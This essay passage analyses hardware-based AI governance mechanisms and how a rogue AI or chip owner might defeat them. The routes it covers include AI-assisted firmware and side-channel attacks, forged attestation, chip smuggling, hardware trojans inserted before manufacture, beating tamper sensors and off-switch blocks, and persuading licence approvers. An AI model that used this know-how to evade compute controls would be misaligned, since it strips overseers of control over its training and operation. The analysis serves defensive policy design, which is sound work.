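AI can do more of the job when the measurements are made in software. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for ways one iPhone app could infer what the user was doing in another. Their system read the documentation, proposed possible leaks and tested each one, because the models sometimes cited features that did not exist. It found 39 new sources of information and could identify which of 100 apps was open with 98.1 percent accuracy. The researchers did not attempt power or electromagnetic measurements, which would need different instruments and other ways of checking the proposed leaks.

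AI agents are also good at analysing firmware. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* reports that the model reverse engineered five devices in 13 hours, with just under 100 prompts from the engineer. PentesterLab (2026) describes a similar experiment in which an agent found flaws in a Netgear cable modem and wrote working attacks against it. A researcher first had to set up access to the hardware, connect the analysis tools and give the agent advice about the device. In both experiments, the human did little work compared with what the agent saved them, but the agent could not have started without that help.

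An attacker also has to make contact with the circuit. One open-source project on GitHub combines a microscope, a motorised probe and an AI agent that chooses which points on a circuit board to examine. The contacts on a board are large enough for such a probe, but reaching the wires inside a modern chip takes an ion beam or similar tool. SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) invited teams to build agents that attack digital chip designs rather than finished chips, and one task was to insert hardware trojans before manufacture.

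None of these systems opened a sealed casing, rewired a chip or attacked a current AI accelerator, but they are still useful to an attacker who has a bench and competent technicians. The earlier estimate that AI could replace the expert during research now has some support for fault searches, power analysis and firmware, but it is still a guess for laser and ion-beam work.

### One chip or ten thousand

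If a server releases a model's weights to any computer that presents a valid attestation report, a thief may need to forge only one report. The thief can spend weeks on one processor and ruin several others along the way.

How many logs an owner can falsify with one stolen key depends on how keys are assigned and checked. Suppose an owner has registered 10,000 chips, each with its own key, and must submit a signed log for every one. Extracting one key lets the owner falsify one log, and the other 9,999 chips still report correctly. But if inspectors check only that a signature is valid, and not which chip it belongs to, the owner can use one stolen key on many machines. TEE.fail worked this way against services that did not know where their computers were. A secret that all the chips share is worse still, and IOActive warns that its attack puts products that have such a secret at substantial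 additional risk.

To escape a usage licence or a limit on training, the owner has to alter each chip that will do the computing. If there are 10,000 chips and each takes 8 hours on a specialised machine, the job takes 80,000 machine-hours. That is about nine years on one machine running day and night, or 33 days on 100 machines. These figures assume that every attempt succeeds and that somebody has already worked out how to alter such a chip.

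Cost might not stop the owner. At $400 to $600 an hour, renting a machine for 8 hours would cost $3,200 to $4,800 per chip, or $32 million to $48 million for the fleet. Leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so the alteration would cost much less than the hardware. Finding 100 suitable machines and people to run them would be harder. Universities rent out ion-beam time by the hour to researchers with a few samples, and a customer who wanted 100 machines for a month would attract attention. A state could build up its own supply of machines, but a rogue AI relying on rented laboratories could not plausibly use that many unnoticed.

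AI mainly shortens the research that comes before the 80,000 hours of machine time. Suppose this research takes six months without AI and one week with it. An owner with one machine would hardly benefit, because the total would fall only from about 9.6 years to 9.1. An owner with 100 machines would finish in about 40 days instead of seven months. AI therefore helps most when the attacker has plenty of equipment, which again favours states and large companies.

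An AI could save much more time by finding an attack that doesn't need an ion beam. Keysight points out that someone could build the RP2350 voltage attacks into a modchip, a small circuit that injects the fault automatically every time the device starts. Modchips typically cost under $100. If one worked on an AI chip, parts for 10,000 chips would cost at most $1 million, and fitting them at half an hour each would take one person 5,000 hours, or a little over two years of work.

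The secure enclosure would greatly increase the labor such an attack requires. If an owner could reach the chip's power supply freely, attacking the whole fleet would take only those 5,000 hours. If getting through the casing safely took another 8 hours per chip, the total would rise to 85,000 hours. Designers could also put thousands of separate locks on each chip, so that bypassing one would achieve little.

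A software flaw would still let an attacker bypass both the casing and the number of chips, and finding such flaws is the work AI can do with the least human help. So the guarantee processor's code may need stronger protection than its casing does.

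## Could an AI corrupt the chip supply chain or make its own chips?

An attacker that can get chips without a working guarantee doesn't have to break the guarantee on a finished chip. It could buy or steal unguarded chips, corrupt the design of a guarded chip before the factory makes it, or manufacture its own chips.

### Getting hold of unguarded chips

The number of chips an attacker needs depends on what it uses them for. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would reach a limit of 10^26 operations in about 96 days. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips. One server with eight GPUs can run many large models, so an AI needs very little hardware just to keep a copy of itself running.

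Smugglers have already moved far more than 30,000 chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

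Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of vendors in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses. The first assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

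In the largest case, according to Epoch AI, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth arrived. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) now alleges that the group in the Supermicro case also worked on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI had counted the two cases separately, so its list may include some chips twice. A court has yet to test these allegations.

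Trade records also suggest smuggling on this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

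The methods used to smuggle chips into China are mostly those of ordinary trade fraud. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, shipments through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also lists direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions.

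A rogue AI could write the orders, invoices and customs forms for a smuggling scheme, but it would still need people to sign for deliveries and show visitors around. One broker's order of 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the site. Buying from an existing smuggler would be easier. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so an AI with a local agent could approach vendors openly.

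Money would be a bigger obstacle. In two of the cases on Epoch AI's list, H100s cost about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price, and resale prices can be one and a half to two times as high. At those resale prices, 30,000 chips would cost $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion. A state can pay that, but a rogue AI would first have to steal or earn the money. Eight chips would cost $300,000 to $400,000.

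Renting chips avoids both the cost of buying them and the need to smuggle them. Epoch AI does not count chips that Chinese customers use remotely in other countries as smuggled, because US rules generally permit this. A rogue AI could also rent unguarded chips remotely through a front company, although the provider could check the customer's identity and cut off access.

Some unguarded chips are also sold legally. Since January 2026, the United States has considered licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The think tank IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. None of these chips has a flexHEG-style guarantee, and adding one after the sale would require the buyer's cooperation.

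Smuggling would be less useful if chips left the factory with a hardware guarantee, because a smuggled flexHEG device would still enforce its rules and would stop when its usage licence expired. A smuggler would therefore want chips that don't yet have the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone could divert components before the processor is added, which is a danger for the retrofitted version they favour. If the guarantee processor is part of the AI chip, the factory prints both together and there is no unguarded chip to divert.

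### Corrupting a chip before it exists

A chip designer sends the factory a layout file that describes every transistor and wire as a shape. The factory uses it to make masks, the templates that print the pattern onto silicon, so anyone who changes the file changes every chip printed from it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that the attacker could be a single factory employee with access to the files, or someone far away who intercepts them or breaks into the factory's storage. A rogue AI could therefore attack without hiring anyone, because the factory would do the physical work.

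A hardware trojan of this kind usually has a trigger that keeps it dormant during testing and a payload that does the damage. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) showed how small both can be by adding a circuit that collects a little electric charge each time a chosen wire changes value. Once it has enough charge, the circuit changes the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the processor.

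The charge builds up in steps as a small capacitor repeatedly fills and shares its charge with a larger one. If their capacitances are C₁ and C₂, each step closes a fraction C₁/(C₁ + C₂) of the gap between the larger capacitor's voltage and the supply voltage. Suppose this fraction is one tenth and the trigger fires at half the supply voltage. Ignoring leakage, the larger capacitor reaches 1 − 0.9^n of the supply voltage after n steps, so the trigger fires on the seventh. In one version, the charge leaks away in about a microsecond. Ordinary programs rarely switch the chosen wire often enough to fire the trigger, but an attacker's program can do so deliberately, without special permissions.

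Yang and colleagues manufactured a processor containing this trojan. The circuit needed as little as one extra gate and took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area, whereas a conventional digital version would have needed 91 cells, the standard blocks designers use to build a chip. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100°C, and none of five ordinary programs triggered it. On a flexHEG device, the trojan would have to be in the guarantee processor. An AI running on the neighbouring AI chip might then trigger it by sending a particular pattern of traffic, without disturbing the casing.

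Other trojans add no circuitry. A transistor's behaviour depends on small amounts of impurities, called dopants, in its silicon. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing the dopants in a gate can fix its output at 1 while leaving the wiring and the other layers that inspectors normally examine unchanged. The paper works through an attack on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The attack fixes most of the bits in the generator's internal memory, so each 128-bit output depends on only 32 random bits. The output still passed NIST's tests for randomness, but someone who knew about the change would have to try only about 4 billion possibilities instead of 2^128.

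A change like this could seriously damage flexHEG. If an attacker could guess the guarantee processors' session keys, it could read their traffic or forge messages between devices.

Dopant changes can only modify existing circuits. Yang and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to give them a sophisticated trigger, and without one, ordinary testing is more likely to reveal them. All of these trojans come from research, and in 2013 Becker and colleagues knew of no real-world case. They thought the attacker's hardest task in practice was probably working out how the design functions and what tests the chip will face.

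AI could help a great deal with that part. To place A2 from a layout file alone, an attacker has to convert the shapes back into a circuit, simulate it to find a suitable wire, and write test programs that reveal which of many unnamed memory cells holds the permission bit. Factories already have software for the first step, and the other steps are also done on a computer. The SETH Lab contest has already given AI agents the task of inserting trojans.

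Human experts can find room for a trojan even when the designers expect an attack. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, three attackers competed against 23 designers in four teams on layouts for a 7-nanometre process. Even the best-defended layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

*T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) protects the most important wires, which a trojan would need to reach, by surrounding them with guard wires. This adds about 1 percent overhead. An attacker would have to move or cut a guard wire to reach the wire behind it. The designer can check for this by sending an electrical pulse down each guard wire and timing the reflections, which change if the wire is shorter or has a new bend.

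Trippel and colleagues accept that an attacker with unlimited time could convert the layout back into a design, add a trojan and generate a whole new layout, but they assume this is impossible before the factory's delivery deadline. That assumption is reasonable for a few dishonest engineers, but much weaker for an AI that can run many copies of itself and already knows how to use the design software.

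### Finding a trojan under the microscope

Inspectors can check whether a factory followed the design by grinding a chip down from the back and photographing it with an electron microscope. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos et al., 2023) tested this on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. Instead of manufacturing chips with trojans, one team altered each chip's design file in ten places, adding four cells and replacing six. The other team compared the files with the photographs and found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the chip with the smallest features.

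The researchers expected machine learning to catch the changes they had missed, according to *Detecting manipulations in microchips* from Ruhr University Bochum, where some of them worked. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues found all of those changes with ordinary statistics. They compared the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections in each cell, and averaged up to 50 photographs of each type of cell to remove noise. The analysis ran on a laptop, and a person needed two to four hours per chip to review the results.

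The table gives the results of both studies, with the number of false alarms in brackets.

| Chip generation | Cells on chip | Imaging time | Added cells found, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (136) | 6 of 6 (30) |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (6) | 6 of 6 (over 5,000) |
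| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 (4) | 6 of 6 (11) | 6 of 6 (16) |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 (17) | 3 of 6 (343) | 6 of 6 (91) |

A few hundred false alarms are manageable, since a person or an image-recognition program can check each one. The 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip came from bright spots in the photographs that the newer method misclassified as vias. The older method works better on those spots, so Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both.

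The team in 2023 chose its changes at random, and a skilled attacker would choose better. Dorschel and colleagues searched each generation's library of cells for pairs that look alike but do different things. Every library had pairs that were almost or completely indistinguishable, and in most of these pairs the two cells gave opposite outputs for the same input. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical via patterns. They made the permission check in a 28-nanometre processor layout approve every request by swapping two cells. They did not manufacture the altered chip. Because this trojan has no trigger, a test that made a forbidden request would expose it. A version with a trigger would need more swaps.

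The designer can remedy this by excluding the lookalike cells early on. When Dorschel and colleagues told the design software to avoid the nine types of cell involved in the five pairs, the 28-nanometre design grew by only 0.013 percent. An attacker could still insert the forbidden cells, but they would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design. Dorschel and colleagues expect more lookalikes in newer generations, though they examined only one library from each.

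The size of a modern AI chip is a harder problem. Photographing slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. An H100 covers about 814 square millimetres, so at that rate it would take one microscope about three and a half years, and the H100's finer features would probably need slower work. Inspectors could realistically examine only the guarantee processor and its immediate surroundings. This is a reason to make the guarantee processor a separate chip on an older process, which would be easier to photograph, though a separate chip is also easier to disconnect or leave out.

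Photographs also can't reveal a trojan that was in the original design. All of these studies assume that the design is trustworthy, so a chip that matches a corrupted design will pass the inspection. An AI that helps write the design would therefore have an easier task than one that alters the file later.

### How many chips to check

Inspecting a chip under the microscope destroys it, so inspectors can only check a sample. If a share p of the chips contains a trojan, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1 percent of the chips contain a trojan, a sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, chance of including at least one. At 36 hours per chip, inspecting that sample would take ten microscopes about a month and a half.

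If only 10 chips in a million are altered, the same sample has a 0.3 percent chance of including one. For a 95 percent chance, inspectors would have to destroy about 260,000 chips, a quarter of the supply. Photographing them alone would take more than a thousand years of microscope time.

Sampling therefore works well against an attacker who needs a lot of altered chips. An owner who secretly wants 10,000 unrestricted chips out of a million has to alter 1 percent of them, which a sample of 300 will probably detect. A trojan in the masks is even easier to find, because it appears on every chip those masks print. Sampling would probably miss ten altered chips, which are too few to train a leading model, but even one may be enough to steal a secret. Somebody would have to swap those chips in after manufacture or print them from separate masks, and then make sure they reached the right data centre.

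The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the sample themselves and recognise a trojan whenever they photograph one. If the owner chooses the chips, the result is meaningless. A larger sample wouldn't help inspectors detect lookalike cells either, because a swap that is invisible on one chip is invisible on all of them.

### Making chips outside the guarantee

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. In 2019 Trippel and colleagues counted three with the 10- or 7-nanometre processes that were then the most advanced: Intel, Samsung and TSMC. They cited an estimate of $15 billion to $20 billion for a 3-nanometre factory. Such a factory has to run almost continuously, at around 40,000 wafers a month, because many of its processes are hard to stop and restart. Most chip companies, and even most states, cannot justify that expense and volume, so they pay someone else to make their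 chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and US export controls restrict their sale to China.

These factories already need few people to handle wafers. Overhead vehicles carry the wafers between machines in sealed containers, and software decides where each container goes next. People still install and repair the machines, trace the causes of faults and adjust the process when too many chips fail. An AI that took over a factory's software could keep it running for a while, but it would soon need technicians, spare parts and deliveries.

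An independent production line would need its own suppliers of printing, etching and coating machines, very pure silicon, specialised gases, light-sensitive chemicals, clean water and steady power. It would also need a plant to package each processor with its memory. Each of those suppliers depends on others. A rogue AI could order some of these things through a front company, but every manufacturer in the industry would know who was buying printing machines for advanced chips.

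China's experience suggests that making chips independently is difficult, even for a large state with experienced engineers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei aimed to produce 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025. The supply was still too small for the most advanced AI training, partly because many developers shared it and the chips tended to have defects.

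Defects are especially damaging for large chips. In a simple model, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect for every 10 square centimetres, about 45 percent of 8-square-centimetre chips have no defects. With ten times as many defects, only about one in 3,000 has none. Manufacturers get more usable chips by switching off faulty sections and by making chips smaller. Even so, a new production line can have every machine it needs and produce almost nothing useful until its engineers have found the causes of the defects.

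Some people expect AI and robots to overcome these obstacles quickly. If robots could build and run factories, the output could go into more robots and factories, and growth would no longer depend on training workers. An industry that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. If one machine learned something about repairing a pump, all the others could use it the same day. AI could also search production data for the causes of defects much faster than engineers do.

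The objection is that much of the delay is physical. A wafer typically spends about three months in an advanced factory, so eight full rounds of trial and correction would take about two years, however quickly an AI analysed the results. Engineers can shorten this by testing parts of the process separately and running many experiments at once, but some problems appear only in finished chips. The printing machines also need their own supply chain of precise parts, and learning to make each part takes time.

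The disagreement is mostly about how long the first complete cycle takes, in which robots build everything needed to make more robots and chips. Yearly doubling would be fast, but it could start only once that cycle exists, and the doubling rate doesn't tell us when that will be. Current robots still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks, so the objection looks stronger for the next few years, but it may not hold for the full life of a guarantee meant to work into the late 2030s. The answer also depends on who is trying. A state that already has factories could use AI to improve them now, while a rogue AI starting with only money would have to build an industry without anyone noticing.

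An attacker could also use worse chips. If its chips were a tenth as efficient as H100s, it would need 300,000 of them to match 30,000 H100s, and about 210 megawatts to power them. That much power use is hard to hide because, as Ansari notes, infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat.

### How many other chips are enough

A guarantee on some chips constrains an AI only while it cannot get enough chips without one. An AI that wants to keep running needs only a few unguarded servers, and the world already has far more than that. The guarantee could still seriously hinder an AI that wants to train a new leading model, but only after guarded chips have replaced most of the present stock.

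Existing chips that lack guarantees will matter less if the industry keeps growing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued and every new chip carried a guarantee, the chips that exist today would make up about 6 percent of the world's AI computing power in three years, even if none of them wore out. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for leading development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears.

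But the 30,000 old H100s that could reach 10^26 operations in 96 days this year could still do so in 2030, as long as they worked. More efficient training methods, which Ansari counts among the main threats to governing AI through hardware, would let the same chips produce a more capable model each year. A guarantee on new chips can therefore keep an attacker well behind the leading developers, but not below a fixed level of ability.

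Governments also have limited time to introduce a hardware guarantee. Ansari reports that the necessary mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. He expects chip production to remain concentrated for roughly that long. If governments start late, the chips may come from factories that never agreed to include the guarantee.

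## Which defences do not depend on the attacker being human?

Much of the protection around secure hardware comes from how hard it is for an attacker to find experts and keep them quiet, and AI makes both easier. Other defences depend on how matter and signals behave, on the number of steps an attacker has to get right, or on dividing a decision among several people. In principle, these should work as well against an AI attacker as against a human one.

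Some defences are hard to classify. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2021) describes the protection a modern chip gets from its tiny wires as a form of security by obscurity, because it relies on the rarity of the equipment for attacking such chips. An attacker who can rent or build that equipment gets past this defence, even though it looks like a physical barrier.

### Sealing the whole device

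In a talk called *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, makes a geometric argument for a sealed casing. He argues that every volume has a surface, so an attacker who wants to read or change what is inside must get something across it. A signal from a small source also falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles, so a noise generator in the wall can drown out what leaks from the chip. He therefore thinks it should be possible to list every way in or out, put sensors on the ways in, and cover the ways out with electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise. The keys that decrypt the memory would come from microscopic irregularities in the device, so cutting it open would destroy the keys and make the device useless.

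This argument does not depend on how clever the attacker is. But Davidad is more confident about software, where he thinks formal proof lets the defender win outright. He calls securing hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks "less clearly possible".

Every attack has to cross the surface, but designers can't deduce every way of crossing it from geometry alone, so they can install sensors only for physical effects they have thought of. The RP2350 had detectors for abnormal voltages, and attackers got past them with a laser and with electromagnetic pulses.

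A working computer also needs openings for power, data and heat. A signal in a wire doesn't spread out as it travels, so distance gives little protection along a power cable. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses this leak for oversight, to tell AI jobs from other work. Its dataset contains 1,610 five-second recordings of the power drawn by an NVIDIA H200, 680 of them adversarial. A thief could study the same cable, so the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for power conditioning as well as radio shielding around the most sensitive machines.

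Noise is a weaker defence against a patient attacker. Averaging N recordings of the same operation reduces random noise by a factor of √N. If the noise is 100 times stronger than the signal, averaging 10,000 recordings reduces it to the same strength as the signal. Designers can change keys before an attacker can collect that many recordings.

### Sensors an attacker cannot rehearse against

Another weakness of physical protection is that the attacker often has more than one chip, which *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes as a problem of principle. An AI could ruin several devices while working out a method, then use it on its target. Randomness can make practising on other devices less useful.

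*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat et al., 2021) proposes monitoring the radio channel between two antennas inside a computer's case. Anything that enters the case changes the channel, and the device raises an alarm when the change exceeds a threshold. However, an attacker with an identical computer could measure the change that inserting a needle causes and transmit a signal that cancels it.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each with two settings. The device changes the settings unpredictably, and each combination alters the path of the radio waves. An attacker with a perfect copy of the computer can't learn from it which combination the original is using. The device can use only combinations for which it has stored a reference measurement, but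 1,000 are enough to leave an attacker a one in 1,000 chance of guessing the current one and a one in 10^30 chance of guessing ten in a row.

In tests, a robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through 250 holes in the lid of a desktop computer. With a radio band 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected every insertion without a false alarm. Such a wide band could breach radio regulations, so the researchers also tried a 20-megahertz band. With a fixed reflector setting, the system missed 77 percent of the insertions. At one frequency, the share missed ranged from 36 to 70 percent depending on the setting. The needle was also metal, which disturbs radio waves more than glass or plastic does. A casing would therefore need other sensors too.

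Götte and Scheuermann make the barrier harder to tamper with by spinning it. A conventional security mesh needs fine, fragile conductors. Theirs uses ordinary circuit boards, which an attacker could easily drill or bridge if the mesh were stationary. An accelerometer on the mesh detects any attempt to stop it. At 1,000 revolutions a minute, for example, a sensor 5 centimetres from the axis would measure about 56 times the force of gravity, and the reading would fall as soon as the mesh slowed.

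A spinning mesh can stop a person with a hand drill, but it would be stationary relative to a machine that rotated in step with it. Building that machine would be difficult, and a mistake would set off the alarm. Still, the defence relies partly on the limits of human hands, so an AI with good robots would have a better chance of defeating it.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes adding thousands of security blocks to each AI chip instead of relying on a single barrier. Each block does a small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stops working unless it has recently received permission. The blocks stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip hidden in a shielded room.

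Permission works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a challenge, which the owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that particular challenge.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, it increases its allowance.
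5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

An owner can't reuse an old licence, because each licence matches only the challenge it was issued for. Suppose a million chips with 1,000 blocks each receive two licences per block per day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new challenge matches any earlier one is about one in 10^26.

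The main design stores no secret on the chip, because checking a signature requires only the public key. An attacker who photographed every transistor would learn nothing that helped to forge a licence, so the ion-beam method used to read the RP2350's keys would be no use here.

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie estimates roughly 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers this budget tight once designers add fault detectors and protection against power analysis, and notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip without their own tamper-proof boundary. The transistor budget seems manageable, since blocks four times as large would still use only 2 percent of the chip's transistors, and power analysis matters little when there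 is no secret to find. Exposure is a stronger objection because an attacker's tools can reach the blocks directly, but Petrie also suggests putting the chip in a secure enclosure.

### How the odds change with the number of blocks

An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness, but Petrie's design requires the attacker to defeat every block without damaging the chip. Suppose each attempt on a block succeeds without damage 99.9 percent of the time and the attempts are independent. With 1,000 blocks, the chance of defeating them all is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. With 5,000 blocks, it is about 0.007. The attacker would ruin around 148 chips for each one freed, and would need almost 1.5 million chips to get 10,000 working ones.

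The work would also take far longer. If each change took ten minutes with an ion beam, making 5,000 changes to each chip would occupy a machine for about 35 days. Altering 10,000 chips would take roughly 950 machine-years, or nine and a half years on 100 machines. An AI could direct those machines well, but it couldn't make a beam cut faster than the material allows. Petrie adds that the features on leading AI chips are smaller than the most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. Better tools will make the work easier, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that ion-beam machines and electron microscopes are already getting cheaper.

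The odds depend heavily on skill. If practice raised the success rate per block from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, the chance of defeating all 5,000 blocks would rise from 0.7 to 61 percent. A robot that repeats the same movement precisely might reach the higher rate more easily than a person.

They are just as sensitive to the number of blocks the attacker has to defeat. Petrie writes in one passage that an attacker must get round "every single security block", but in another that disabling the majority would be enough. Chipmakers routinely sell chips with faulty sections switched off. If a chip could likewise keep working when the attacker failed to defeat up to ten of its 5,000 blocks, an attacker who succeeded 99.9 percent of the time per block would free almost 99 percent of chips. The blocks therefore have to control functions that no program can avoid, and Petrie recommends checking the layout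 to confirm that several blocks guard every path.

### What makes all the blocks fail together

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the blocks fail independently of each other. Five thousand copies of one circuit share its design flaws, so an attacker who found a way to make one block accept a false licence could use the same method on all of them.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the design contains such a flaw and the attacker finds it. The chance of freeing a given chip is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.007, or about 5.7 percent, instead of 0.7 percent. Adding more blocks can't bring the chance below 5 percent. An attacker who finds the flaw can also free every chip of that type without ruining any.

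A voltage fault can also disturb many blocks at once, because they all share a power supply. Unlike a slip with an ion beam, a failed voltage fault often leaves the chip unharmed, so the attacker can try again. If each attempt gave a few more blocks an allowance, the attacker could unlock the chip gradually. Petrie proposes making the blocks perform their checks at random times and adding detectors that reset the allowance after a suspected fault. These resets would undo the attacker's earlier successes, but they rely on the kind of detector that attackers evaded on the RP2350.

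Petrie's main remedy for shared flaws is to mix several designs on one chip. Some blocks could use different ciphers, including ones intended to resist quantum computers. Others could count licences in permanent memory instead of generating random challenges. One type uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each challenge requires 50 of them. After 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded every answer would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a typical challenge. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year with a one-second delay per guess.

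An attacker could shorten this by requesting a new challenge after every wrong guess, because some challenges happen to ask mostly for known bits. The average chance of success is then (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, the attacker would need about six weeks on average for one block. Designers could fix this with longer answers or a limit on attempts. It also makes sense to mix designs, because a lock that looks sound can easily have a shortcut like this one.

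This variety does not help if someone steals the authoriser's private key, because the blocks would accept every licence signed with it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names forged licences as a major risk for any scheme of this kind. Nobody could replace the matching public key after a theft, because it is part of the chip's wiring. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only some of them.

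A thief might find people easier to attack than the cipher. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines*, written for an open-source security chip, point out that theft and bribery become more likely when strong encryption depends on one global secret. The off-switch moves the secret from millions of chips to a staffed office. An office is easier to guard than a chip in its owner's hands, but an AI could try to persuade the staff.

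### Limits that apply to a superintelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, an essay about their report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) apply similar reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human. The limits of computation, information and physical manipulation would still apply to such a system. They want security engineers to build defences from these limits and to state exactly what the attacker can do. They aim to make attacks require more resources and time, so that people have a better chance of noticing them, but they don't expect perfect containment.

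In their example, two people, Alice and Bob, try to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Once AIvan can find stored keys, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. They later add shielding against radio leaks and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is destroyed after one use.

These measures limit attackers in different ways. Trying every key of a 128-bit cipher at 10^18 keys a second would take about ten trillion years. But an attacker may not need to try them all, because nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no shortcut. A one-time pad is safer in this respect. A ten-letter encrypted message could decrypt to any possible ten-letter message, depending on the key, and all the keys are equally likely. The encrypted text reveals only the message's length, so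 even a more intelligent attacker could learn nothing else from it.

Critics reply that people of ordinary intelligence have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. Shielding doesn't stop an employee from carrying a secret out of the room, and encryption doesn't help if the person with the key hands it over. Critics also doubt that defenders have enough time, because strengthening and repeatedly testing so much equipment could take years, while AI might improve much faster.

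The first objection is right about systems but doesn't refute the limits. Stuxnet got into the plant without breaking a law of physics. Attackers went around the barrier through a person or a permitted connection, so a limit protects a system only when it blocks every route. The objection about time is harder to answer for AI chips, because guarded chips would replace older ones slowly.

Alice and Bob also have an easier problem than the designers of a compliance guarantee, because they trust each other and control their own equipment. A chip's owner may be the attacker, and has the chip in a private laboratory. Information theory can protect a licence on its way to the chip, but an attacker could still cut the wire that carries the chip's decision.

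### Requiring several people to approve

Vermeer and Heitzenrater say an AI might get round the other safeguards by persuading people, but they argue that it can't count on succeeding and that every attempt risks exposure. Requiring several people to approve an action makes persuasion harder still. The earlier finding that AI out-persuaded debate champions supports such a rule, since it suggests that no single approver is safe enough.

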